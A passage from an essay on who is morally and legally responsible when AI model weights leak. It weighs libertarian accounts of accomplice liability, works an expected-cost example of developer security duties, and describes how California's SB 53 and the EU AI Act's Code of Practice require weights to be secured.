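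Some libertarians would object that a leak harms nobody until another person decides to misuse the model. Rothbard held that a speaker who urges a crowd to burn and kill is not guilty of the rioters' crimes, because each rioter chooses freely. On that view, the person who posted the weights is not responsible for the hospital attack either. Kinsella holds accomplices liable, but someone who posts weights without intending an attack may not count as one. That person is more like a guard who leaves an armoury unlocked. The robbers are chiefly to blame for what they do with the rifles, but the guard had a duty not to make the rifles so easy to take, and the people the robbers shoot have a complaint against him too.

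The strength of this complaint depends on how much each person adds to the danger. The first person to publish a dangerous model adds a great deal. Someone who shares a file that thousands already have adds little, unless she makes it easier to misuse, for example by removing the model's refusals and publishing the result. Someone who runs the model at home to write letters endangers nobody, so she does not wrong the public, though she may wrong the developer.

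A careless developer can also wrong people by letting its weights escape, whether or not it owns them. A company that stores explosives badly endangers its neighbours even if the explosives belong to a customer, and a developer that controls the only copies of a dangerous model is responsible for them in much the same way. A contract-only theorist can therefore deny that the developer owns the information in its weights and still hold it responsible for guarding them.

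Legal protection for the developer is most attractive when it comes with a duty to keep the weights secure. In the earlier example, making knowing users liable saved the developer $40 million a year but raised the chance of a leak from 6% to 8%. Suppose each leak also causes $3 billion of expected harm to other people. Their expected loss then rises by $60 million a year, from $180 million to $240 million, which is more than the developer saves. If the developer also had to keep its strong security, the chance of a leak would fall to 4% and the expected harm to others to $120 million. The total cost to everyone would be $200 million a year, compared with $270 million when strangers are free to use the weights and $290 million when knowing users are liable but the developer may weaken its security.

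### Laws that require developers to secure weights

California and the European Union now impose duties of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

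The Act does not set a minimum security level, so a company could comply with a modest plan as long as it described the plan honestly and kept to it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million per violation, so a patient injured by someone using a leaked model would need another legal ground to sue the developer.

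The EU's AI Act is more demanding on paper. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The requirement does not settle whether those insiders include the sophisticated ones Anthropic excluded from ASL-3. Signatories must also report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within five days of learning about them, even if nobody has yet been injured.

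Under the Code, a company need not keep guarding a model's weights once anyone can download them or a more capable model. These exceptions make more sense if the purpose is to protect the public rather than the developer. Stealing a weaker model adds little danger when a more capable one is already available, but the developer may still be earning money from the weaker model and may still have a trade secret in its weights.
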